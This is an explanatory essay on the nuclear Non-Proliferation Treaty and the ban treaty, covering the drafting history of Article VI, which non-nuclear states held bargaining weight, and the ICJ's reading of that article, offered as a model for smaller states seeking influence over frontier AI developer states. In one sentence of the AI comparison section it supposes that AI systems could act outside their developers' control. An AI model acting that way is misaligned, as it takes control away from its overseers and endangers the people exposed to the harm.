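# The Leverage of Non-Nuclear States over Nuclear Powers, and Its Lessons for Pressure on AI Developer States

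## The two treaties and why they are compared with AI

Two global treaties set the terms between states that have nuclear weapons and states that do not. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, most members promised never to acquire the weapons, and in exchange all members, including the five that already had them, promised to negotiate disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW, or the ban treaty), which 122 states adopted in 2017, bans the weapons outright, and no state that has them has joined. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now study both treaties because countries that do not build the most capable AI systems face a similar problem of how to influence a dangerous technology that only others possess.

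### The nuclear powers and the NPT

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

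Only five of the nine nuclear powers are legally "nuclear-weapon states". Article IX of the NPT, reprinted in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), limits that category to states that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), Britain, France and China met that test. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined, would therefore have to disarm to comply. A majority of members cannot change the date on their own, because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

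The articles that matter most for relations between the two classes are these:

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state to get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear states must accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material.
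- Article IV: all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to do so must help others develop it.
- Article VI: all parties must pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament.
- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and after 25 years the parties must decide how long to extend the treaty.

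Article VI is a single sentence. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end "the nuclear arms race at an early date" and bring about "nuclear disarmament", and to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". In 1965, the UN General Assembly had asked for the negotiations that produced Article VI to reach an "acceptable balance" of obligations between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

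IAEA inspectors verify one half of the exchange, that non-nuclear states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. The other half, Article VI, has no inspectorate and no fixed deadline. Members instead examine how the treaty is working at a Review Conference, normally held every five years, where they try to adopt a final document by consensus. The most recent conference, in 2026, was the third in a row to end without one, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

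Membership of the NPT is nearly universal, with 191 parties, 186 of them classed as non-nuclear. These figures include North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a handbook for diplomats, notes that it is still disputed whether the withdrawal took legal effect. China and France did not join until 1992, and Palestine was the last to join, in 2015. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined.

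### The ban treaty

The ban treaty imposes the same prohibitions on every party. Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a reprint of the text with a record of signatures, applies them "under any circumstances". A party may not develop, test, make, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, receive, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do these things, seek such assistance itself, or let another state station nuclear weapons on its territory.

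Much of this is not new for non-nuclear members of the NPT, because Article II of that treaty already bars them from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The TPNW's clauses on threats, encouragement and stationing go further. They most affect the umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's for protection. Ban Monitor, a project that tracks and favours the treaty, counts 33 of them in *The status of the TPNW* (2026): 29 in Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. None of the 33 has joined the TPNW. On Ban Monitor's reading, a state that joins gives up that kind of protection permanently.

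Article 4 lets a nuclear power join the treaty in two ways. It can dismantle its arsenal before joining and then let an international authority verify the result. Or it can join while still armed, but it must then take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them under a binding plan with a deadline. A country that hosts another state's weapons can also join if it has them promptly removed. No state has yet used any of these provisions.

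A state that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, but it becomes a party, bound by the treaty, only when it formally confirms this by ratifying. A state that never signed can become a party in one step by accession. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report, states that the ban treaty had 75 parties on 30 November 2026, when its first review conference opened, and that a further 26 states had signed without ratifying. The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty* records the accession of Tonga, the seventy-fifth party. Combined with the March 2026 record, these figures mean that 96 states have signed, that 70 of those have ratified, and that five more acceded without signing.

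Supporters say that a majority of the world's states now back the treaty, which is correct if signatories are counted (101 of 197). Only 38 per cent of states are bound by it. All of these except the Cook Islands and Niue are also parties to the NPT, so nearly every government that has accepted the ban had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

| | NPT | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1 July 1968 | 20 September 2017 |
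| Entered into force | 5 March 1970 | 22 January 2021 |
| Parties, start of December 2026 | 191, counting North Korea | 75 |
| Signed but not ratified | None | 26 |
| Nuclear powers among the parties | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France; North Korea disputed | None |
| Notice of withdrawal | 3 months | 12 months, longer if the state is then at war |
| Votes needed to adopt an amendment | Majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and all parties on the IAEA's board | Two-thirds of parties |

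### Leverage and where it could come from

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by giving, withholding or threatening something it cares about. By this definition, a nuclear power that scraps old warheads to save money has not yielded to leverage, even if non-nuclear states had been asking for the cut for years. A threat works only if the target believes it, which depends largely on how much carrying it out would hurt the threatening state. Non-nuclear states have five possible sources of leverage over the nuclear powers.

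The most direct form of leverage is a threat to acquire the weapon. A state that could build a bomb can demand concessions for not building one. This was a real possibility in the mid-1960s. The *NPT Briefing Book* (CSSS and JMCNS, 2019) names eleven places that observers then thought technically able to follow France and China in building nuclear weapons within ten years. Five were American allies (Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy and Japan), Sweden and Switzerland were armed neutrals, and India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan were involved in regional conflicts. Both superpowers had reasons to stop them. Washington feared that a nuclear-armed ally could drag it into a catastrophic war, and Moscow saw that it might soon have several nuclear-armed states along its borders. But few countries have ever been able to make this threat, and any that joins the NPT as a non-nuclear state promises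 not to acquire nuclear weapons. It would have to break the treaty or withdraw from it to use the threat again.

Members of a treaty can bargain by threatening to leave it or to refuse to renew it, and Article X of the NPT provided for both withdrawal and a decision on renewal. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice, although North Korea is the only one that has announced its withdrawal. The decision on renewal came once, in 1995, at the end of the treaty's first 25 years. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so they can no longer threaten to refuse renewal.

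Another source of leverage is control of something the other side needs, such as a material, a component or a piece of territory. Control is strongest at a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding the product stops or slows everyone downstream. Uranium ore looked like a chokepoint at the start of the nuclear age, when Belgium, Canada, Britain and the United States had arrangements to monopolise the world supply. According to CSSS and JMCNS, new deposits in Canada, the United States and Australia showed that the monopoly could not last. Territory is harder to replace. From the late 1950s the United States planned to keep nuclear weapons on allied soil, under American custody, for allied forces to use in wartime. A host government that wants the weapons removed can refuse the use of its territory, which gives it leverage that a critic elsewhere lacks.

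Non-nuclear states can also ask for something in return for their consent, because it confers legitimacy. The NPT gives five arsenals a legal standing that the other four lack, and that standing depends on the continued acceptance of 186 other parties. Many of those parties deny that they ever agreed to permanent arsenals. An early draft of the 2026 Review Conference's final document included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. According to the UN account, that language was among the passages cut or weakened by the fourth revision. After the conference failed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume other states would keep meeting their non-proliferation obligations if the nuclear-weapon states neglected their own disarmament obligations. Diplomats call this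 claim linkage, and it combines the value of consent with the threat of withdrawing cooperation.

Stigma, unlike the other four, requires neither a bomb programme nor a supply to cut off. It aims to delegitimize a weapon, making it so unacceptable in law and public opinion that keeping it does a government more political harm. The ban treaty's supporters rely mainly on stigma, following a campaign that focused on the human consequences of nuclear war. On 4 December 2026, the treaty's first review conference adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Deterrence, the idea that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attack, is the main justification nuclear powers give for their arsenals, so the declaration challenges that justification as well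 as the weapons.

### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in a few countries build these systems, and the leading developer states are the United States and China. Many researchers think that such systems could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside their developers' control. An engineered pandemic would spread beyond the country whose company trained the model. Countries such as Kenya and Portugal would share the damage, yet they have no vote on which systems American and Chinese companies train, how quickly, or with what precautions. Non-nuclear states have been in much the same position for decades, exposed to the effects of a nuclear war that other governments would decide to fight.

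Some writers therefore look to the nuclear treaties for a model, and the two treaties suggest different ones. Under an agreement modelled on the NPT, states without frontier AI would accept inspections and limits on building it, in return for a share of its benefits and a promise of restraint from the developer states. Under one modelled on the ban treaty, they would outlaw the most dangerous systems among themselves without waiting for the developer states, and rely on law and public opinion to influence those states. Both proposals have to account for AI being a commercial product in everyday use, unlike a warhead. They are also separate from the debate over AI in nuclear command systems, which has already divided governments along familiar lines. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* records that 118 states voted for Mexico's resolution on that danger at the UN General Assembly's 80th session and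 nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

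## How Article VI entered the 1968 treaty

The first agreed outline of a non-proliferation treaty contained no promise of disarmament. Ireland began pressing for a treaty at the United Nations in the late 1950s, when the United States had little enthusiasm for one. According to the State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a once-secret official history, Washington feared that an agreement might interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements or that the Soviet Union would evade it. The United States voted against Ireland's 1960 resolution, although Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway supported it. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted another Irish resolution, which called for an agreement with two undertakings. States with nuclear weapons would agree not to hand over control of them or the information needed to make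 them, and other states would agree not to make them or acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT grew out of these undertakings.

The superpowers then argued for five years about West Germany. The United States read the Irish resolution as allowing both American nuclear weapons on allied soil and a proposed jointly owned NATO nuclear force. The Soviet Union insisted that a treaty must rule out the joint force because it would give West Germans access to nuclear weapons. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) dates the end of the dispute to late 1966, when the joint force had been abandoned and NATO's existing arrangements had survived.

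Non-nuclear states had meanwhile set out what they wanted in return. In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, sponsored by the non-aligned members of the disarmament committee in Geneva. It listed five principles. The treaty should have no loopholes, contain the "acceptable balance" of obligations, and be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. It should also have workable provisions to make it effective, and should not affect the right of regions to keep nuclear weapons out of their territory. The resolution was not binding, but delegates who wanted a disarmament clause could now cite a text that the Assembly had approved.

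Most of the drafting took place in that Geneva committee, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up in 1961. Five members came from NATO, though France refused to take its seat, and five came from the Warsaw Pact. The other eight were non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairmen and worked out the treaty text in private meetings. West Germany and Japan had no seats and had to work largely through Washington.

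### The superpower drafts of August 1967

American officials knew well before the first joint draft that many governments would dislike its inequality. In April 1967 Henry Owen, who headed policy planning at the State Department, warned that non-nuclear states had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018, National Security Archive) reproduces his memorandum with other declassified records. In May, Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told William Foster, the chief American negotiator, that it would be difficult to persuade non-nuclear countries to join unless the treaty committed the nuclear powers to scale down and eventually disarm. Foster agreed with the aim but did not think he could write specific measures into the text and "still get a meaningful treaty". He offered a statement of intentions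 and a review conference to look into progress instead.

The non-aligned delegates in Geneva wanted more than that. V. C. Trivedi of India asked for a treaty that would ban the manufacture of nuclear weapons and oblige the nuclear powers to negotiate reductions. Alva Myrdal of Sweden favoured combining the non-proliferation treaty with a ban on all nuclear tests and a halt to the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that weapons require, though she already doubted that the test ban or the production halt had much chance.

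On 24 August 1967 the superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts of the treaty. Neither had a disarmament article. The preamble declared an intention to stop the arms race and to achieve nuclear disarmament as part of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, under which states would give up conventional forces as well. Burr notes that both governments considered that larger goal virtually impossible to negotiate, so the preamble tied nuclear disarmament to something neither expected to happen. The drafts would have lasted indefinitely, with a single review conference after five years. The superpowers left Article III, on inspections, blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

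### The Mexican article and its redrafting

Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed four amendments on 19 September 1967. They covered disarmament, peaceful nuclear energy, nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and regional nuclear-free zones. He complained that the preamble did not mention a test ban. His own disarmament article named specific measures but required the nuclear-weapon states only to negotiate them, which he called an "imperfect obligation". According to Harries, he told the committee that anyone who insisted on writing in specific measures straight away was in effect opposing any treaty.

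The American delegation reported widespread support for a disarmament article and advised Washington to accept one without a list of measures. One reason was that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission now opposed a comprehensive test ban. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, did not want a list either. The article then went through several versions.

| Draft | Who must negotiate | What they must negotiate |
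|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 19 September 1967 | Nuclear-weapon states | "With all speed and perseverance, to arrive at further agreements" on a test ban, an end to weapons manufacture, the elimination of stockpiles, and general disarmament |
| Roshchin, early October | Nuclear-weapon states | The same, but with "cessation of the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament" in place of the list |
| Washington, 5 October | All parties | "Further verifiable agreements" on the arms race and disarmament; no mention of speed |
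| Joint draft, 18 January 1968 | All parties | "Effective measures" on the arms race and disarmament |
| Joint draft, 11 March 1968, after Swedish amendments | All parties | Adds "at an early date", and "disarmament" becomes "nuclear disarmament" |

The change from "agreements" to "effective measures" had little to do with the non-nuclear states. Washington wanted the word "verifiable" in front of "agreements". Roshchin objected strenuously, since the two sides might one day make reductions by mutual example that nobody would need to verify. An American delegate, Samuel De Palma, said that the United States might drop "verifiable" if the reference to agreements went too, and the Soviet side suggested "measures". A quarrel between the superpowers about inspection thus removed the reference to reaching agreements on the arms race from the operative text. (What the remaining words require in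 law is a separate dispute.)

By mid-October the two delegations had a text they could recommend to their capitals. Moscow accepted it in November with some drafting changes, but would not let the co-chairmen present it until they had settled the article on inspections. The non-aligned members, who had heard almost nothing about their amendments, were angry. At an informal meeting on 16 November, the delegate from Romania, a Warsaw Pact member that sided with them on this, complained that there had been no dialogue. A Swedish representative told the Americans afterwards of a "deep and growing resentment". The United Nations yearbook for 1967 records that the committee adjourned in December without finishing the treaty.

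The non-nuclear states also had a way to apply pressure in the General Assembly. Pakistan had started a movement for a conference of non-nuclear states, and a preparatory committee wanted to hold it in March and April 1968, possibly before the Assembly debated the treaty. Both superpowers opposed the plan. According to the second part of the American history, State Department (2018), 21 countries pressed ahead anyway, and the American and Soviet delegations agreed to support them if they moved the conference to August. When Moscow agreed to submit a complete draft on 18 January 1968, Washington thought the likely reasons included the risks of that conference and a Soviet conclusion that Moscow would gain nothing more on inspections. The prospect of a meeting that non-nuclear states could call without superpower consent probably helped to end the delay, although it did not change the wording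 of the disarmament article.

Sweden did change them. By then Myrdal had given up the package. She conceded that it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" to oblige states to arrive at agreements, and that a list of measures would be counterproductive. On 8 February she proposed the two insertions in the last row of the table and a line in the preamble recalling the 1963 partial test ban's commitment to seek an end to all tests. Washington welcomed the "moderation and reasonableness" of her amendments, and Moscow accepted them on 10 March. They mattered because the January draft had mentioned the nuclear arms race but only "disarmament" in general. A nuclear power could therefore have argued that the article dealt with its warheads only as part of a much wider negotiation.

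### The time limit and the review conferences

Pressure for a time limit came mainly from American allies. Italy wanted a renewable 15-year treaty, and its ambassador in Geneva called a permanent treaty an "iron corset". West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, spoke of his responsibility to younger Germans. The 25-year figure came from the Soviet side. In August 1967 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Italians that Moscow would probably not accept anything less, and in October Soviet delegates said a shorter period was not worth considering.

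In December the United States proposed a conference after 25 years, followed by a right for each party to leave. The Soviet Union kept the conference but deleted the right to leave. In its version, a majority would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, objected that unless the majority let the treaty end, a government could then leave only by invoking the ordinary withdrawal clause. The United States accepted the Soviet wording for the January draft but reserved the right to reopen it, and the wording remained in Article X. Harries describes the 25-year limit as a political "pressure valve", because it made the sacrifice of the non-nuclear states look at least partly conditional. The parties removed that limit in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

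Japan, Romania and others also wanted regular reviews. Moscow argued that these would contradict the idea of a treaty without end, though Roshchin once said he might consider further conferences if the nuclear parties could veto them. De Palma answered that to the non-nuclear states this would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. The final text, which follows a Swedish proposal, provides for one conference after five years and others at five-year intervals if a majority asks for them. Britain proposed an amendment so that reviews would also cover the purposes of the preamble, which contained most of the disarmament language. Moscow at first resisted, doubting that states could fulfil the preamble's promise of general disarmament in the near future. Foster replied that many delegations would accept the British amendment in place of specific disarmament measures, which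 neither superpower wanted.

British officials told West Germany that treaty reviews would give non-nuclear states serious leverage. According to a January 1967 brief quoted by Harries, reviews would let these states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried to supply a consequence by making lack of disarmament an explicit ground for withdrawal, but failed. The treaty gave dissatisfied states a regular occasion to complain, but review conferences could not impose anything.

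### Security guarantees and the Latin American zone

States that gave up the bomb wanted promises that nuclear powers would not attack them with nuclear weapons, and that someone would help them if one did. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered a treaty clause banning the use of nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear state that had none on its territory. The offer excluded NATO members that hosted American warheads, which was part of its appeal to Moscow. The American Joint Chiefs opposed any such pledge because it would give up "the deterrent effect of US nuclear superiority". By the summer of 1967 six of the eight non-aligned members of the committee wanted Kosygin's clause or something like it. India preferred a promise of help, and Sweden held back because a non-use clause would cause political difficulties for the United States.

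The co-chairmen left both promises out of the treaty. Instead, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain proposed a UN Security Council resolution in March 1968, and the Council adopted it in June as Resolution 255. It welcomed the intention of certain states to give or support immediate help, in accordance with the UN Charter, to any non-nuclear party that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The Council's permanent members could still veto any action, so the resolution added little to what the Charter already allowed.

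Mexico obtained a non-use pledge through a regional treaty. It had led the negotiation of a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America, often called the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967. The preamble, as printed in the United Nations treaty series, cites Resolution 2028 and the principle of an acceptable balance. The treaty came into force between Mexico and El Salvador in April 1968. A protocol for the nuclear-weapon states commits them not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Richardson reported in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson)* that the United States had signed the protocol on 1 April 1968 and that Britain had ratified it. An American lawyer told Romania that Washington would accept the pledge in Latin America, though it refused one in a global treaty, because the zone was limited and the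 United States had special relations with the region. The Soviet Union was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to ratify the protocol, in 1979.

### The General Assembly vote and the final text

The draft then went to the General Assembly, where Mexico sought its neighbours' support. García Robles (1968), in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*, explained that Latin American delegations prepared changes to the text and that the superpowers accepted some of them. Argentina and Brazil still did not support the treaty because it banned peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons. On 12 June 1968 the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including those of France, India, Argentina and Brazil.

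| What non-nuclear states asked for | Who asked | What the treaty gave them |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on all nuclear tests | Mexico, Sweden, Burma | A line in the preamble recalling an earlier commitment to seek one |
| A halt to fissile material production | Sweden, Burma | Nothing specific |
| Cuts in arsenals | Mexico, Romania, Brazil, India, Spain | A duty on all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith |
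| A pledge not to attack them with nuclear weapons | Egypt, Romania | Nothing in the treaty; a protocol to the Latin American treaty gives one to that region |
| A promise of help against nuclear attack | India, Nigeria | Nothing in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution |
| A time limit | Italy, West Germany, Spain, Switzerland | A majority decision on extension after 25 years |
| Regular reviews | Japan, Romania, Italy, Sweden, West Germany | One after five years, then others if a majority asks |
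| Failure to disarm as a ground for withdrawal | Sweden | Nothing |
| Protection for nuclear-free zones | Mexico | Article VII, which confirms the right to create them |

The non-nuclear states did best on procedure and on matters within their own regions. They obtained no commitment requiring a nuclear power to dismantle a warhead, end production or stop testing by any date.

### Who had bargaining weight

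West Germany had the most leverage. Roshchin told Foster that its membership was essential, and the governing coalition in Bonn was divided. Its finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, threatened to resign if the government signed. West Germany and its neighbours cared a great deal about Article III because they already had their own inspection system under Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. The co-chairmen worked from August 1967 to January 1968 on wording that would let Euratom members keep that system and negotiate jointly with the IAEA. Washington also gave its allies confidential interpretations of Articles I and II that protected NATO's nuclear arrangements, and told the Germans there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected these interpretations.

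Italy and Japan obtained less. Italy wanted the treaty to come into force only after 80 ratifications, including those of the ten countries with the most nuclear power capacity. The United States refused, since that would have given a veto to countries such as India, Israel and South Africa, and it persuaded Italy to drop the idea. Japan received a written explanation that the treaty would not prohibit nuclear power reactors or certain experimental facilities it planned to use. Both countries resented what Italian officials called "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. In the same records, American officials warned that a country could legally come close to a bomb under the treaty and then withdraw, so the ability to build one kept some of its value after a country signed.

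None of these allies used its influence to force cuts in American or Soviet arsenals. West Germany asked in March 1968 for a more concrete Article VI, and Miki had pressed for disarmament from the start. But Harries points out that at the same time West Germany was asking for a greater say in NATO's nuclear defence, and Japan was negotiating over the protection it received from American weapons. Governments in that position wanted a promise of disarmament they could show their voters, and had less reason to insist on one that would soon bind the United States. Sweden had no such protection and could have built a bomb. It pushed harder for disarmament than any of these allies and still had to abandon its package.

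Mexico could not offer to give up a bomb option in exchange for concessions, because it had no prospect of building a bomb and had just renounced nuclear weapons in a regional treaty. Yet all four of its amendments became, in revised form, Articles IV to VII of the NPT. The State Department history calls the Brazilian, Burmese, Indian and Swedish proposals of 1967 "obviously unacceptable" and notes that the co-chairmen paid particularly close attention to Mexico's. Castañeda had told the committee that the draft was on the whole satisfactory, and he left Articles I and II alone. The superpowers could therefore accept his amendments without reopening the articles they cared about most, and they expected the amendments to win over other non-aligned states.

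The nuclear powers also weakened Mexico's proposals. Under Mexico's original article on peaceful nuclear energy, reproduced in a State Department telegram from Geneva, states able to help others "have the duty to contribute". The American delegation feared an open-ended obligation, Roshchin agreed that the phrase was unacceptable, and the final text has "cooperate in contributing" instead. The disarmament article had lost its list of measures in the same way. Good drafting got Mexico's proposals into the treaty, but it could not make the nuclear powers accept terms they were willing to leave out.

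### Why India refused to sign

India made the most demands and could refuse to join the treaty. Trivedi objected that the treaty placed controls only on non-nuclear countries, did not stop one nuclear power from helping another, and did nothing about nuclear weapons stationed abroad. He wanted every party to stop making nuclear weapons. India also insisted on a right to develop peaceful nuclear explosives, which the United States considered indistinguishable from bombs.

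China made the problem worse because it had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and a thermonuclear one in June 1967, and it would not be joining the treaty. India wanted a credible guarantee against China, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi gave no credence to the proposed Security Council resolution and saw no advantage for India in the treaty. Vikram Sarabhai, who headed India's atomic energy commission, told the American ambassador that India did not intend to make nuclear weapons but should still refuse to sign the treaty. He thought it would leave existing arsenals free to grow and China free to develop its own, while India gave up part of a useful technology.

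American diplomats tried to win India over by arguing that Article VI obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament measures to balance other states' renunciation of nuclear weapons, "as India had insisted". This described the article's purpose fairly, but India had demanded actual measures, not just negotiations. Chester Bowles, the American ambassador, then suggested that India sign while declaring that it would withdraw if the nuclear powers did not meet its criticisms within a reasonable time. Washington rejected the compromise, partly because other states might have attached conditions of their own. On 18 April 1968 an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing the treaty in its existing form.

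India's motives for that decision are difficult to separate. The American embassy attributed it entirely to domestic politics. Harries writes that India was already moving towards a weapon by the mid-1960s. If so, its complaints about disarmament also protected its option to build one. Whatever the motives, the objections were reasonable, and many governments that did sign shared them.

India's refusal had little effect on the text, because the ability to refuse carried weight only where the other side needed the signature. Owen advised Rusk in December 1967 that Indian abstention would not be fatal and that the United States might as well accept it gracefully. Foster agreed that the treaty should not wait. India and West Germany could both have built a bomb, but the superpowers thought the treaty could work without India, while Moscow would not accept it without West Germany.

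### Whether the treaty was a "grand bargain"

Diplomats often describe the NPT as a grand bargain in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and, in return, the nuclear powers promised to disarm and to share peaceful technology. The historian Jonathan Hunt has argued that non-nuclear states wrote their own preferences into the treaty. The negotiating record contains good evidence for this. Articles IV to VII began as Mexican proposals or incorporated them, and Burr concludes that Article VI would not have existed without pressure from non-nuclear states. Rusk told Brazil's foreign minister in May 1968 that the two superpowers could have concluded a treaty long before if it had been up to them alone. They spent the autumn of 1967 on Mexican amendments, which they would have had no reason to do if no other state's consent had mattered.

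Other evidence suggests that the superpowers made the treaty for their own reasons. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says they largely negotiated the final text between themselves. American officials told India that their main concern, and they believed Moscow's too, was to reduce the risk of hostilities involving nuclear weapons. According to the State Department history, Soviet interest began with fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and later broadened into worry about China and the Middle East. Both governments had these motives regardless of Article VI, and neither was willing to reopen Articles I and II.

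British Foreign Office papers support the same conclusion. The hardest questions for London were nuclear sharing in NATO and the role of IAEA inspections, and its negotiators gave relatively little attention to Articles IV and VI. They may still have seen value in the disarmament clause. Fred Mulley, the British minister in Geneva, told the committee that the treaty would not last without some progress on disarmament, and Britain had the reviews extended to the preamble. But officials tend to spend their time on clauses that would constrain their government, and an undertaking to negotiate, with no list of measures and no deadline, constrained Britain very little in 1968. Burr adds that a test ban and a halt to fissile material production were already on the agenda, which made the article even easier to accept.

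The treaty did involve a bargain, but a limited one. The nuclear powers needed signatures, and in return they promised to negotiate on disarmament and agreed to periodic reviews and a decision on the treaty's future after 25 years. They refused to make the non-proliferation obligation depend on any act of disarmament. Every government that signed knew this, because India and Sweden had asked for such a condition and failed to get it. Harries argues that most governments signed anyway for their own security, because for most countries more nuclear-armed neighbours were a worse prospect than an unequal treaty. That interest also weakened their bargaining position, since they stood to lose by holding out. When Yugoslavia asked for firmer disarmament commitments in April 1968, Foster answered that he could not list specific measures in Article VI. The Yugoslav ambassador replied that his country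 realised it would have to accept a more modest treaty than it would like.

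## What Article VI requires of the nuclear powers

Article VI legally binds the NPT's members, but lawyers disagree about whether it obliges them to achieve nuclear disarmament or only to make an honest attempt. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, concluded that they must achieve it. American officials have argued since the treaty's early years that an honest attempt is enough. In 2014 the Marshall Islands asked the ICJ to apply the article to individual nuclear powers, but the court dismissed the cases without considering what the article means.

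### The wording of the article

The duty falls on "each of the Parties", so Mexico owes it as well as the United States. American drafters had extended it in October 1967 from the nuclear-weapon states to all parties. But the article does not divide up the work, and a country without warheads has little to offer in a negotiation about reducing them. Christopher Ford, who has worked on the treaty as a scholar and as an American diplomat, drew on the phrase in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He argued that if the United States was in breach, as critics usually charge, many other members must be too, since most governments do nothing to bring about general disarmament. The phrase also excludes states that never joined the treaty, among them India, Pakistan and Israel.

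Article VI requires each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith". It does not specify a forum, who should call the first meeting, what a willing state must do if the others stay away, or what a nuclear power may do in the meantime. A government that replaces its ageing missiles while offering talks may be taking sensible precautions, or it may have no intention of giving the missiles up.

The words "at an early date" apply only to ending the nuclear arms race, so the article sets no date for disarmament. It also does not define "arms race". In 2007, Ford thought the arms race between the United States and Russia was over. But New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, according to *A Broken Bargain*, a commentary from the British research group BASIC. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are also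 enlarging their arsenals. If this amounts to a new arms race, the duty to end it presumably applies again. Ford reads the article as also requiring states to help prevent new arms races.

Article VI requires the parties to negotiate "effective measures relating to" nuclear disarmament. That could mean measures that eliminate nuclear weapons, or cuts that leave thousands of warheads in place. The preamble fits the weaker meaning, since it mentions measures "in the direction of nuclear disarmament". But the article lists disarmament separately from ending the arms race, which suggests that its drafters wanted more than a halt to the buildup.

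Article VI also requires negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces too. No such treaty is in prospect, so it matters whether nuclear disarmament has to wait for one. Article VI lists the two separately, but the preamble refers to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a general disarmament treaty. A nuclear power that relies on the preamble can put off giving up its last warheads indefinitely.

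### The court's reading: states must reach a result

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court held that using the weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this applied in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The fourteen judges split evenly on this main answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court then turned to disarmament as the best way to end the uncertainty.

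The International Court of Justice (1996) declared unanimously that states have a duty to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and to conclude them. The negotiations must lead to disarmament "in all its aspects under strict and effective international control".

The court reasoned that Article VI creates a legal obligation with a definite object, nuclear disarmament, and that states must perform their treaties in good faith, a rule found in the UN Charter and in the general law of treaties. It therefore concluded that the duty goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct" and is "an obligation to achieve a precise result". States have to "pursue and to conclude" negotiations.

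The opinion contains almost no argument for that last step. A defender could argue that a government negotiating honestly intends to reach the goal of the talks, and that after decades without a result, it is hard to believe the government has that intention. But this would show only that failure is evidence of bad faith, not that states have a duty to succeed. The court also cited a 1995 Security Council resolution in support, but that resolution, like Article VI, only urges states to "pursue" negotiations.

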